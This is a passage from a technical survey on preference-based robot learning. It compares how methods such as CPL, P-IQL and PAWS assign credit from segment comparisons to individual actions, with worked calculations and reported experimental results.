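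| Task | Behavior policy | P-IQL, dense | CPL, dense | P-IQL, sparse | CPL, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin picking | 55.6 | 70.6 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 83.2 |
| Button press | 15.6 | 16.2 | 24.5 | 19.5 | 29.8 |
| Door open | 54.0 | 69.0 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 77.9 |
| Drawer open | 60.1 | 71.1 | 83.6 | 76.2 | 79.1 |
| Plate slide | 34.4 | 49.6 | 61.1 | 55.5 | 56.4 |
| Sweep into | 42.3 | 60.6 | 70.4 | 73.4 | 81.2 |
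| Average | 43.6 | 56.2 | 66.6 | 63.1 | 67.9 |

CPL beat P-IQL on every task with dense comparisons and on five of six with sparse ones. On the sixth, opening a door, the two differed by about one point, much less than the variation between runs. The losing segments contributed to CPL's performance, since a baseline that imitated all the segments and then only the winners averaged only about 51 percent on both datasets.

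Hejna and colleagues conclude that dense comparisons suit CPL especially well because they provide more informative pairs of winners and losers. CPL's average lead over P-IQL is larger on the dense data, about 10 points compared with 5 on the sparse data, but most of that change comes from P-IQL doing worse on the dense data. CPL did better with dense data on three tasks and with sparse data on the other three. The datasets also differ in size, with only an eighth as many segments in the dense one, so CPL did about as well there with far less recorded behavior and far more labels. Nobody could provide the 3.1 million labels in the dense dataset, though a perfectly consistent person could rank its 2,500 segments with fewer than 30,000 comparisons.

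A more controlled experiment kept the same 5,000 segments and varied the number of comparisons per segment from 2 to 16. CPL improved with more comparisons on every task except plate slide. P-IQL changed less and sometimes got worse. Hejna and colleagues suspect that P-IQL's reward model no longer fitted the data. On the door task, the reward loss ended near zero with 2 comparisons per segment and near 0.16 with 16. They had tuned all the methods at 10,000 comparisons and did not retune them, so tuning may explain part of the difference between CPL and P-IQL.

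CPL's gain may have come from more precise segment scores. Five thousand segments can supply at most 4,999 independent rows to the matrix, and even the smallest of these datasets had 10,000 comparisons. If those comparisons already linked nearly all the segments, later ones added almost no independent rows and mostly refined the scores. A single comparison shows only which of two segments scores higher, but comparing a segment with many others gives a more exact estimate of its score. This should help any method that learns from segment scores, but it doesn't separate the steps inside a segment.

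CPL's advantage was smaller with camera images. It led P-IQL by 3 points on average with dense comparisons and by less than 1 with sparse ones. Hejna and colleagues think P-IQL improved because randomly shifting the images helped it learn better values.

The simulated labels followed the regret model, which CPL assumes. Hejna and colleagues argue that this should help P-IQL too, because the reward it learns then approximates the advantage, so looking one step ahead is enough to find the best action.

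They also tested human judgments on simulated walking and hopping robots. Each dataset had only 100 or 500 judgments, so they trained a model to predict which of two whole segments a person would prefer, then used it to label dense comparisons for CPL. CPL outscored P-IQL 109 to 89 on one hopping dataset, but P-IQL outscored CPL 72 to 48 on one walking dataset. They suspect that the judgments on the walking dataset didn't follow the regret model, because one person had made them using rules planned in advance.

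None of these experiments tests whether the policy assigns credit to the right steps. Taranovic and colleagues tested a learned advantage function more directly and found that its predictions were much better for whole segments than for single steps.

### Covering steps or covering trajectories

Whether any algorithm can learn a good policy from a set of recordings depends on what the recordings contain. Theorists usually measure this by coverage, which compares the recordings with a target policy, often the optimal one. Step coverage is the largest ratio, across all steps and state-action pairs, between how often the target policy visits a pair and how often the recordings do. Trajectory coverage is the same measure for whole trajectories. Lower ratios are better, and the two can differ enormously. If the state doesn't depend on earlier actions and the behavior policy picks the right action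 half the time at each of 64 steps, the step ratio is 2 and the trajectory ratio is 2^64, or about 18 billion billion. If it picks the right action 90 percent of the time, the trajectory ratio is still about 850.

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) proves that good step coverage is not enough for learning from trajectory comparisons, even if the true reward is a sum over steps. For any limit above 1 on the step ratio, there are problems in which every algorithm falls short of the optimal policy by at least a fixed amount, no matter how many comparisons it gets. Step coverage is enough if people instead compare two actions in the same state and near-ties between the best action and the others are rare.

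Their own algorithm keeps every reward function that explains the comparisons almost as well as the best one, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance across them. Its guarantee depends on a more refined measure of coverage, which divides each wrong reward function's error in judging the target policy against a reference policy by its error on the recorded comparisons. This measure is at most the square root of the trajectory ratio, and it can be much smaller when the possible reward functions are simple, such as linear functions of a few features.

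This measure shows which parts of the null space are harmful. Suppose the data contain only the comparison of {g, n} with {b, m}, and the reference policy produces {b, m}. A reward function that gives n the credit due to g makes no error on the data and correctly judges a target policy that produces {g, n}. The learner can safely repeat {g, n} without knowing which action made it better. If the target policy instead produces {g, m}, the same reward function misjudges it while its error on the data is still zero, so the ratio is infinite. A learner needs correct credit for single actions to recombine them. This may partly explain why CPL can raise success rates while most of its step scores remain undetermined.

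Ren and Xie (2026) seem to contradict this. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, they prove that step coverage is enough to learn from trajectory comparisons. Like Zhan and colleagues, they use an algorithm that fits a reward model and plans cautiously, so their result doesn't directly apply to CPL. They assume that the total reward is a sum over steps and that the learner's reward and value functions are flexible enough. They also assume that both trajectories in every comparison come from the same behavior policy, which chooses each action from the current state alone. Zhan and colleagues allow other distributions of trajectories.

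That last assumption seems to explain the difference. In a dataset with equal numbers of {g, n} and {b, m}, each action appears in half the segments, so the step ratio is at most 2, but g and n always appear together. If g and b lead to the same second state, a behavior policy that looks only at the current state can't produce such a dataset, because its choice between n and m can't depend on whether it took g or b. The dataset will then also contain {g, m} and {b, n}.

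Hejna and colleagues' recordings come close to this favorable case, because they generated each dataset with a single policy and added random noise to its actions. Recordings pooled from several people may be further from it. If a skilled operator approaches smoothly and grasps cleanly, and a clumsy one does neither, the two behaviors will mostly occur together. Comparisons between the operators then show who is better, but not whether the smooth approach or the clean grasp matters.

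*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) contains a related result for language models that receive one outcome label per response. Under standard coverage assumptions, learning from outcome labels instead of step-by-step labels increases the data needed by at most a factor polynomial in the number of steps. The paper suggests that any gap between the two methods in practice probably comes from the algorithms.

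Even polynomial growth can require many trajectories. Ren and Xie show that when each trajectory has a single numerical label, the number of trajectories needed for a given accuracy grows with the fourth power of trajectory length, and that no algorithm can do better. Doubling the length therefore requires 16 times as many. Their guarantee for comparisons has the same growth, multiplied by constants that depend on how verdicts relate to scores. Zhan and colleagues' guarantee has a similar constant, which rises steeply as the range of scores widens. This is because the verdict is almost certain when one trajectory is far ahead, so it reveals little about the size of the lead.

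All of these guarantees with modest data requirements assume that a trajectory's outcome is the sum of its step results. Ren and Xie also consider tasks in which a trajectory succeeds only if every step does, so the outcome is the product of the step results. The number of labeled trajectories needed can then double with every additional step, even if the step ratio is at most 2 and actions always have the same effect, because almost every recording fails and a failure doesn't show which step caused it. Judging a recording only by whether the drawer ended up open is closer to this case than to adding up the merits of 64 actions.

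## Why does the signal weaken with long segments and many joints?

The number of action components (one number per joint at each step) that share a verdict grows with both the length of the segment and the number of joints. A 16-step segment from a 7-joint arm contains 16 × 7 = 112 components. A 64-step segment contains 448 for the same arm and 1,536 for a 24-joint hand. In CPL's loss, extra joints have much the same effect as extra steps, because both add terms that may be unrelated to the verdict.

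### How the update grows

Take a Gaussian policy that moves D joints for K steps, with the same standard deviation d in every component and no correlation between components. A segment's log-probability is then

log π = −Σ (a − μ)² / (2d²) + constant

The sum runs over all K × D components, and the derivative with respect to one mean is again (a − μ)/d². If the recorded actions came from this policy, each a − μ has an average of zero and a variance of d², so each squared derivative averages 1/d². The gradient with respect to all the means has an expected squared length of

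K × D / d²

Going from 112 components to 448 quadruples this and doubles the length itself.

In practice, one network produces all the means, so the derivatives combine into changes to shared parameters. The growth with K × D still holds if the parameters affect each mean about equally and the deviations are independent, so that the cross terms cancel on average. If a different policy produced the recorded actions, the terms change in size but not in number.

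A lower learning rate would undo the growth in length. The real trouble is that most of the added length is random.

### How many comparisons it takes

Suppose people always prefer the segment in which one component is higher, such as the angle of the wrist at the moment of the grasp. All segments pass through the same K states, and the factor 1 − P stays at 0.5. In the decisive component, the winner's action exceeds the loser's by 1.13 standard deviations on average. In every other component, the difference averages zero and has a variance of 2d². After averaging over N comparisons, the useful part of the update has a squared length of 1.13², or 1.27, and the random part has one of about 2KD/N, apart from a common factor. The two are equal when

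N ≈ 1.57 × K × D

| Set-up | Components | Decisive component's share of one update (squared length) | Comparisons until the useful part equals the random part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 steps, 7-joint arm | 112 | 0.9% | about 175 |
| 64 steps, 7-joint arm | 448 | 0.2% | about 700 |
| 64 steps, 24-joint hand | 1,536 | 0.07% | about 2,400 |

The same counts apply if the verdict depends on a fixed weighted sum of many components, because the average update still points in only one direction.

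These figures measure the accuracy of the whole update. The average for the wrist at the grasp is equally accurate with 112 components or 1,536. A method designed on the assumption that only one component matters could identify it from a few dozen comparisons in all three cases, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of K × D. CPL's loss doesn't include that assumption, so with 1,536 components it also moves the other 1,535 means, each in a random direction.

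Correlation between actions can reduce the number of comparisons needed. Robots move smoothly, so an arm that is slightly too far left at one step is usually too far left at the next. If each joint's deviation stays the same for eight steps, the 448 components behave like 56 independent ones, and about 90 comparisons are enough instead of 700, but no comparison can distinguish the effects of those eight steps. The gradient may also get longer. If the network treats the eight steps alike, their deviations add up instead of partly canceling, and the squared length is eight times what it would be with independent deviations.

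The main robot experiments on direct methods do not directly test the part of this calculation that concerns joints. All six Meta-World tasks that Hejna and colleagues used have the same four-number action. Assmus and colleagues trained a simulated ant, a half-cheetah and a swimmer, which have different numbers of joints but also different bodies, rewards and dynamics. Neither group varied the number of action dimensions alone. Researchers could do so by adding dummy joints that move at random and affect nothing.

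### When the logistic function goes flat

Long segments also produce large differences in score. In the Gaussian example, each component adds a random amount with variance one half to its segment's log-probability. The difference between two segments' log-probabilities therefore has variance K × D and a standard deviation of about 11 for the short arm segments, 21 for the long ones and 39 for the hand.

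The logistic function is nearly flat when the score difference is large; a difference of 5 gives a probability of 0.993. With a temperature of 1, about 81 percent of pairs of 64-step arm segments differ by more than 5 before the policy has learned anything from the verdicts. In half of these pairs, the winner happens to have the higher score, so the factor 1 − P is below 0.007 and the comparison has almost no effect on training. The loser has the higher score in the other half, and the factor is close to 1.

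This matters for credit assignment because the policy can predict a comparison's outcome correctly for the wrong reason. If the winner's harmless movements lie close to the policy's means, their log-probabilities can outweigh everything else in the comparison. The comparison then contributes almost no gradient, even though the policy has learned nothing about the grasp that decided the outcome.

Losses that use log-ratios to a reference policy, like DPO's, start with the difference for every pair of segments at zero, but they can saturate later. If training moves every action mean by a tenth of a standard deviation, the differences already have a standard deviation of about 3 across pairs of long arm segments and 5.5 across pairs for the hand.

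### What temperature and averaging change

A lower temperature α shrinks all score differences by the same factor. At 0.1, the three standard deviations fall to 1.1, 2.1 and 3.9. Hardly any pairs of short arm segments then differ by more than 5, compared with 2 percent of pairs of long arm segments and 20 percent of pairs for the hand. In the Meta-World experiments, the random noise in the recorded actions was small compared with the scale of the loss. By the same kind of calculation, it would produce score differences of only about 0.3, so saturation was probably not a problem there at the start. Hejna and colleagues varied the temperature on the drawer task and found that CPL generally did well at all the values they tried.

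The drawback of a low temperature is that log-probabilities must change more to fit the same verdict. At a temperature of 0.1, the log-probabilities of the two segments must differ by 30 to give the verdict a probability of 0.95. In the Meta-World version, which uses squared distances, a single four-number action can contribute at most 16 to that difference if the actions and the policy's proposals all stay between −1 and 1. A difference of 16 gives a probability of only 0.83. To fit the verdict better, training has to change the policy at other steps too, even if only one action mattered.

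When all segments are equally long, dividing each sum by the number of steps is equivalent to lowering the temperature, by a factor of 64 for 64-step segments. This overcorrects, because random differences grow only with the square root of the length. After averaging, the standard deviation of these differences is 0.66 for the short arm segments and 0.33 for the long ones. In a 64-step segment, a decisive action that shifts the log-probability by 3 shifts the averaged score by less than 0.05.

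Averaging is more useful when segment lengths differ. For a 7-joint arm with a standard deviation of 1, each ordinary step adds about −10 to the log-probability, so ten extra steps lower the sum by about 100 regardless of what the robot did in them. Averaging removes this penalty, but it makes one mistake in 16 steps count four times as much as one mistake in 64, whereas the regret model sums mistakes and so weights both equally. Neither remedy changes the decisive component's share of an update.

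### Weighting recorded segments by probability ratios

CPL compares recorded segments as they are. Some other methods use segments from an old policy to estimate how well a new one would perform. They use importance weighting, which gives more weight to segments that the new policy is more likely to produce. The weight is a product with one ratio per step:

w = Π π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

Small changes in the policy compound because the weight is the product of the ratios at each step. If the new policy makes each recorded action 2 percent more likely, each ratio is 1.02, and the weight is about 1.1 after 5 steps, 2.7 after 50 and 400 million after 1,000.

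Real ratios fall on both sides of 1 and partly cancel, but the weights still spread out quickly. Each step's ratio is also a product over the joints, so the spread again depends on K and D together. Suppose the new policy's mean differs from the old one's by a tenth of a standard deviation in every component. The usual measure of effective sample size divides the number of segments by the average squared weight. By this measure, 10,000 weighted segments are worth about 3,300 unweighted ones for 16 steps of the arm and about 110 for 64 steps. For the hand, they are worth less than one, because a few very large weights determine the estimate.

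A common remedy is clipping, from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Clipping replaces any ratio outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearest limit. The loss then uses the lower of the clipped and unclipped estimates, so once an action's probability has moved past the limit in the favorable direction, moving it further doesn't improve the loss.

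Clipping makes the estimates steadier but biases them toward the old policy. If the old policy chose a good action half the time and the new one chooses it 90 percent of the time, the correct ratio is 1.8. Clipping the ratio to 1.2 treats the data as if the new policy chose that action only 60 percent of the time. Clipping also applies first to the actions whose probabilities have changed most, which include the decisive ones if training is going well.

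The effect of clipping also depends on whether it is applied to each step or to the whole product. Assmus and colleagues multiply ratios over both segments and clip each step's ratio separately. With limits of 0.8 and 1.2, this would leave the ratios of 1.02 unchanged, so their product would still be 400 million. Clipping the whole product would limit its size, but in the example with 448 components, only about 4 percent of segments would have a weight within the limits.

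### Diffusion and flow policies

All of this assumes the learner can compute the log-probability of a recorded action. This is hard for a diffusion policy because many different sequences of denoising rounds can lead to the same action. Sohal, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DIA*, note that each round has a density with a simple formula but the finished action does not. A flow policy also starts from random numbers, but it follows a learned velocity field to turn them into an action. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Policies for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes log-probabilities under these policies as generally intractable.

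Flow policies are common in vision-language-action models (VLAs), large pretrained policies that map camera images and an instruction to robot actions. These models often produce an action chunk, the actions for several steps at once. In *FlowPRO*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot with chunks of 50 steps and 20 numbers per step. Each chunk has 1,000 components, more than twice as many as 64 steps of the 7-joint arm, though far fewer of them vary independently in a smooth movement.

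Vatsa and colleagues work around the missing likelihood in diffusion policies by adding up the log-probabilities of the rounds. *Outcome-Balanced PPO and Policy-Induced Flow Rectification for Flow-Based VLA Policies* (2026) describes a version for flow policies, which adds noise to each round so that every round has a Gaussian density. This makes the sums longer still. With ten rounds per action, the sum over 64 steps of the arm has 4,480 components.

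It also creates a second credit problem, since the learner must work out which rounds made an action good. Sohal and colleagues address this by learning a value for partly denoised actions. In a simulated two-arm transport task, this raised the return by 23 percent over a method that gives all rounds the same advantage apart from a fixed weighting, though the success rate only rose from 90 to 91 percent. In a lamp assembly task, success rose from 35 to 47 percent. These experiments used numerical rewards, so they don't show whether the method would work with comparisons.

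Another approach replaces the log-probability with the error that the policy was trained to reduce. For flow policies, Wu and colleagues use

ℓ(s, a) = average of ‖v − (a − ε)‖²

score = (β/2) (ℓ_ref − ℓ)

Here ε is random noise, v is the velocity the policy predicts from a mixture of noise and action, and a − ε is the correct velocity. The average is over many noise samples and mixtures. An action scores well if the current policy has a smaller error on it than the reference policy does. This score only approximates the likelihood ratio. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) notes this limitation when it uses such errors to replace the ratios in importance weighting. Vatsa and colleagues object that such approximations bias the estimates.

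The stand-in also makes it easy to satisfy a comparison in the wrong way, because the error on a losing action can grow without limit. When Wu and colleagues tested plain DPO on a real packing task, the policy's error on the winning actions became larger than the reference policy's. The robot succeeded in only 13 percent of attempts from familiar starting positions and 5 percent from unfamiliar ones. Imitating the winning actions without contrasting them with the losing ones gave 90 and 75 percent. Adding DPO's contrast to imitation lowered these figures to 87 and 70 percent. The contrast helped only when combined with a regularizer that penalizes scores far from zero for both actions, which raised success to 94 and 91 percent.

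Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem with DPO for diffusion policies in *PrefPI*. The loss could improve because the error on losing samples rose, even if the error on winning samples didn't fall. They stabilized training by capping the losing samples' contribution and penalizing any further increase.

Wu and colleagues also compared their loss, which contrasts two chunks in the same state, with one that contrasts whole trajectories. Policies trained with their loss succeeded 3 to 7 percentage points more often in all eight combinations of task and base model. They attribute this to the trajectory loss constraining only the sum of the log-ratios, which weakens the signal for each state as the trajectory gets longer. This agrees with the calculation for Gaussian policies. But the trajectory method also lacked the regularizer and, because of memory limits, trained on only some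 of the states, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap came from trajectory length.

Matching states can also help without a person's corrections. In *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026) trained robots to fold clothes in a preferred way, using denoising errors in place of likelihoods. Two of the losses they tested compare camera images from winning and losing demonstrations and give more weight to samples that look alike. This should let more harmless actions cancel, although similar images don't guarantee similar states.

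Rho and colleagues' own method avoids the pairwise loss. A person picks the best of a batch of runs, and the policy learns to produce both the chosen runs and successful runs in general. When it generates an action, it exaggerates the difference between the two. With 150 labeled runs, a real arm carried a cube at a height of 19.8 centimeters, up from 10.7. The method needs no likelihoods and doesn't push the policy away from losing actions. But it still treats every moment of a chosen run as preferred, so it works better for a preference like carrying things higher than for one that depends on a single grasp.

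### Actions as tokens

Other VLAs divide the range of each action number into bins and predict a bin as a language model predicts a word. The resulting probabilities are easy to compute, but they don't reflect how far apart two actions are. Suppose a joint's range has 256 bins and the recorded action falls in bin 128. If a policy gives that bin a probability of 0.01, the recorded action's log-probability is the same whether the remaining 0.99 goes to bin 129 or bin 250. The robot would move almost exactly as recorded in the first case, but would move the joint close to the end of its range in the second.

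Training can therefore lower the probability of a losing action without correcting the mistake. If probability moves from bin 128 to bin 129, the loss falls but the robot makes nearly the same movement. A Gaussian policy can't shift probability this way because its density changes smoothly with distance. *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this mismatch by converting the predicted tokens back into movements and weighting each training sample by the distance between the predicted and recorded movements.

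## Is it better to leave the credit undivided?

Comparisons reveal much more about a segment's total score than about how that total divides among its steps. Taranovic and colleagues argue that the learner should therefore use only the total. Their method, preference learning with advantage-weighted segments (PAWS), was presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. It trains the policy to imitate recorded segments and gives every action in a segment the same weight.

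Giving a whole recording one weight is an older idea. *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics* (2021) describes an imitation method that weights every step by its demonstration's overall score. The paper notes that this fails to emphasize the most important steps.

### From comparisons to weights

PAWS first trains a network that gives each state and action a score A(s, a), using the usual Bradley-Terry loss on the segments' summed scores S. Most methods would then train the policy on the network's scores for single steps. Taranovic and colleagues object that the comparisons tested only the sums.

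Because of this learned function, PAWS falls between direct and two-phase methods. The comparisons don't train the policy directly, but PAWS uses no reinforcement learning, so it needs no value function to trace rewards back to earlier actions. Hejna and colleagues rejected this kind of two-step approach as naïve because a network's scores may not form a valid advantage function. PAWS avoids part of that problem, since adding the same amount to every step's score doesn't change the relative weights of equally long segments.

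In the second phase, PAWS looks for a new distribution p over the recorded segments. It should have the highest possible average score without moving too far from the original distribution p_D:

maximize Σ p(τ) S(τ), subject to KL(p ‖ p_D) ≤ ε

Here τ is a segment, and the limit ε defines what is called a trust region. The solution multiplies each segment's original probability by an exponential weight:

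w(τ) = exp(S(τ) / λ)

The number λ depends on ε. The policy then imitates the reweighted recordings by maximizing

Σ w(τ) Σ log π(a_t|s_t)

where the first sum runs over segments and the second over the steps in each.

The weights are never negative, so PAWS doesn't push the policy away from losing segments as CPL does. In the earlier drawer example, it would weakly imitate the clean grasp in the losing segment, but it would imitate the lost grip in the winning segment as strongly as the useful pull on the handle.

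### How selective the weights are

If λ is very large, all the weights are nearly equal and PAWS becomes behavior cloning. If λ is very small, the policy imitates only the few segments with the highest scores. The effective sample size, used earlier for probability ratios, shows where a given λ falls between these extremes:

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The table shows the result for three segments with scores of 2, 1 and 0, after scaling the weights to add up to one.

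| λ | Weight at score 2 | Weight at score 1 | Weight at score 0 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 2.92 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 1.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 1.31 |

With λ at 1, the policy learns from the three segments about as if it had two equally weighted ones.

Choosing ε by hand is awkward because a sensible limit depends on the number of action dimensions and the size of the dataset. Taranovic and colleagues instead choose the effective sample size, as a share of the data, and search for the λ that produces it. They used 10 percent for Meta-World and 30 percent for the walking robots. In a test of shares from 5 to 50 percent on three Meta-World tasks with 500 comparisons, success was highest with a 10 percent share. With 50 comparisons, a much larger share worked best. The main experiments used 10 percent for both dataset sizes, so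 PAWS could probably do better with little data than its reported results suggest.

### What happens to the neutral action

In the earlier example with two-step segments, people preferred {g, n} to {b, m} 88 percent of the time, so the segments' scores differ by 2, although g was the only action that mattered. With undivided weights and λ at 1, {g, n} gets 7.4 times the weight of {b, m}, however the network splits that difference between the steps. A policy that imitates the weighted segments therefore chooses g over b 88 percent of the time, and n over m just as often.

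Step weights depend on how the network divides the difference among the actions. If it happens to assign the whole difference to n, the policy chooses g only half the time. PAWS can't miss the decisive action in this way, but it also copies the actions that came with it. If n were a small mistake that g more than made up for, PAWS would copy n as strongly as it copies g.

More varied recordings correct this. If the data contain {g, n}, {g, m}, {b, n} and {b, m} equally often, n appears in as many heavily weighted segments as m. The policy then chooses g 88 percent of the time and n half the time, which is right. So averaging over segments can give single actions the correct credit even when the weights are undivided, if there are enough segments and the actions vary independently.

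### Results with simulated labels

Taranovic and colleagues tested PAWS on ten Meta-World tasks, with 50 or 500 comparisons of 64-step segments and ten training runs per setting. They computed the scores with either a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which scores each step separately, or a Transformer, which processes the whole segment before scoring its steps. The baselines included Preference Transformer, a two-phase method whose reward model is also a Transformer. The table gives average success rates in percent. The last two rows are for methods that use the same kinds of score networks as PAWS but weight each action by its own score.

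| Method | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 46.2 | 57.3 |
| CPL | 42.9 | 67.6 |
| P-IQL | 48.9 | 70.7 |
| Preference Transformer | 50.1 | 73.5 |
| PAWS (MLP) | 50.8 | 78.3 |
| PAWS (Transformer) | 51.6 | 78.2 |
| Step weights (MLP) | 40 | 67 |
| Step weights (Transformer) | 44 | 63 |

With 500 comparisons, PAWS leads the best baseline by almost 5 points, though CPL beats it on the button and drawer tasks. With 50 comparisons, PAWS leads Preference Transformer by at most 1.5 points, which is small compared with the variation between runs, and plain behavior cloning beats both versions of PAWS on three tasks.

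On four simulated walking and running robots, the better of the two PAWS versions had the highest return in every case. The other version sometimes fell behind. With 50 comparisons on the half-cheetah, for example, the MLP version scored 810, below behavior cloning's 1,019.

### One set of scores, two kinds of weight

The last four rows of the table are the most relevant to whether to divide the credit. With 500 comparisons, switching from segment weights to step weights lowered success by 11 points with the MLP and 15 with the Transformer. The largest drop was on the door task with the Transformer, from 96 to 64 percent. The exception was the lever-pulling task, where the switch made hardly any difference. With 50 comparisons, step weights did worse than behavior cloning, which doesn't use the comparisons.

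Taranovic and colleagues attribute the drop to a distribution shift: training evaluates the network on whole segments, while the policy update uses it on single steps. This fits the Transformer, which takes a whole segment as input in training. It fits the MLP less well, because the MLP takes a single state and action as input both during and after training. After training, however, its errors no longer cancel in a sum. The MLP's 11-point drop therefore suggests that the main problem is the undetermined split of credit between steps.

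They also measured how closely the trained policies' rankings of the steps inside a segment matched those of the policy that had supplied the labels. For each segment, they ranked the actions by their probability under each policy, then computed Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.22 with segment weights and 0.05 with step weights. Policies trained with undivided credit thus ranked individual steps somewhat better, as the averaging in the four-action example would predict.

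But 0.22 is still a weak correlation, and it varied widely between tasks. It was 0.57 for closing a faucet and −0.26 for pulling a lever. For sweeping an object into a hole it was 0.00, yet the policy succeeded about 74 percent of the time. A policy can evidently succeed without ranking the steps correctly, perhaps because most of what it imitates is good enough.

### Recordings from four policies

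The way Taranovic and colleagues collected their data favors undivided weights. For each task, they saved four policies at different stages of training and took equal numbers of samples from each. On the door task, these policies succeeded 2, 41, 83 and 100 percent of the time, so a segment from the first policy probably consists mostly of poor actions, and a segment from the last probably consists mostly of good ones.

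The labels strengthen this pattern. The best of the four policies also labeled the segments, scoring them by the log-probabilities it gave to their actions, so its own segments should tend to score well. Much of the learning problem was then to recognize which policy had made a recording, and one score per recording is enough for that. Across the ten tasks, the four policies averaged about 51 percent success and the best policy for each task averaged about 95 percent, so even PAWS, at 78 percent, missed much of the possible improvement.

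Suppose the true quality of an action has a standard deviation of 1, and the network's score for each step is that quality plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 4. The table shows the correlation between an action's true quality and two possible weights: the action's own score and the total score for its 64-step segment.

| Quality within a segment | Error in step scores | Action's own score | Segment total |
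|---|---|---|---|
| Same for all 64 actions | 4 | 0.24 | 0.89 |
| Same for all 64 actions | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Independent for each action | 4 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Independent for each action | 0 | 1.00 | 0.13 |

Real recordings fall somewhere between two extremes. If quality is the same throughout a segment, the total is a far better guide to a single action than the action's own score, because the errors average out. If quality is independent from step to step, the total is almost useless for judging any one action, even when the network makes no errors, and even a poor step score is the better choice.

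Taranovic and colleagues expect the same reversal. They write that step weights would probably do better on data like those of Hejna and colleagues, who added random noise to every action. They also list segments that mix good and bad actions as a limitation of PAWS, but consider their own data more realistic because robot operators differ in skill.

Some evidence supports this. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) cites an earlier finding that removing the worst demonstrations from a dataset recorded by several people can significantly improve the trained policy. But skilled operators make mistakes too. *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes hesitations, detours and failed attempts even in successful demonstrations. When a person takes over from a failing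 robot, the same recording contains both the robot's error and the person's correction.

### Ten people's judgments

Taranovic and colleagues also collected human judgments on the button and door tasks. Ten people, none of them authors, each made 50 comparisons per task, choosing between two videos shown side by side with no option to declare a tie. Each of the ten training runs used one person's judgments.

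On the door task, the MLP version of PAWS succeeded 86 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for Preference Transformer, 74 for behavior cloning, 64 for P-IQL and 56 for CPL. Its lead over Preference Transformer was significant only under the less strict of two corrections for multiple tests. On the button task, the methods performed about the same, with the two versions of PAWS at 57 and 56 percent and Preference Transformer at 55.

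The trial shows that PAWS can learn from 50 judgments by one person. It provides little evidence on whether to divide the credit, because it compared PAWS with other methods but not with step weights from the same network.

### Harmful, or badly estimated?

None of these experiments shows that accurate credit for single steps is harmful. The step weights came from a network that had learned only from totals. When segments are one step long, the two kinds of weight are the same, and Taranovic and colleagues found that step weights deteriorated sharply only as the segments grew longer. P-IQL and Preference Transformer also rely on learned step scores, yet they outperformed the step-weighted policies with 500 comparisons. They pass those scores through a value function, which may smooth out some of the errors.

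Assigning credit to individual steps can work well on poor recordings when the rewards are known. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, found that reinforcement learning on recorded data can significantly outperform behavior cloning when the data are noisy or rewards are rare. Their tests included robot manipulation.

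Li and colleagues tested step credit on a real robot arm that inserted computer parts and tightened small screws. They trained the robot to imitate recorded actions, weighting each one-second chunk by how much closer it brought the robot to success. To measure this, they linked similar-looking states across all their recordings and searched for the shortest route from each state to a completed task. A chunk that made no progress got a weight of zero, even in a successful episode. This method had the highest final success rate on all four tasks. A rival method that took its chunk weights from learned action values did less well. Li and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate value estimates, which can give harmful chunks too much weight. They didn't test a single weight per episode, so their results support accurate step credit over inaccurate step credit, but don't directly show that it beats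 PAWS.

Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested undivided credit in *Temporal GRPO*, using reinforcement learning from success and failure. The standard method they started from runs a policy several times from the same situation and gives every action in a run the same credit, positive if the run did better than the group's average and negative if it did worse. A robot that grasps and carries an object correctly but drops it at the end gets negative credit for the grasp as well. In a controlled test, an update of this kind made the robot less reliable at the parts of the task that all the runs had completed. When they credited each part separately, those parts stayed almost unchanged, and the part where the runs had diverged improved most. Across a benchmark of two-armed tasks, separate credit reached 76 percent success, compared with 59 percent for a method that used the same information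 about progress but spread the credit over the whole run.

PAWS should have less of this problem, because it never gives negative credit and its segments are shorter than whole episodes. Zhou and colleagues also had an advantage that methods learning from comparisons lack, because they read the simulator's internal state to determine when the robot had completed each part.

Undivided weights therefore seem to be a good way to handle unreliable step scores, especially when recordings differ mainly in the skill of whoever made them. A more direct test would weight each action by its log-probability under the policy that supplied the labels. If those step weights beat the segment weights, bad estimates would explain most of PAWS's advantage.

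Taranovic and colleagues themselves suggest combining the two by keeping the segment's weight but letting a learned factor adjust it at each step. Other researchers have looked for better step weights outside the comparisons, such as in expert demonstrations (*Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

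## How long should the compared segments be?

PAWS gives a lost grip the same weight as the useful pull next to it. Shorter segments reduce this problem, because a verdict on 8 steps covers only 8 actions. They also yield more verdicts, and Assmus and colleagues point out that when each answer is a choice between two options, many short comparisons provide more information than a few long ones with the same total length.

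The drawback of short segments is that the judge sees less of what the actions led to. An 8-step clip of the drawer task may show the gripper closing too early but end before the handle slips out. A clip of the approach ends before anyone can tell whether the hand will reach the handle at an angle that allows a grasp.

### What happens when a recording is cut up

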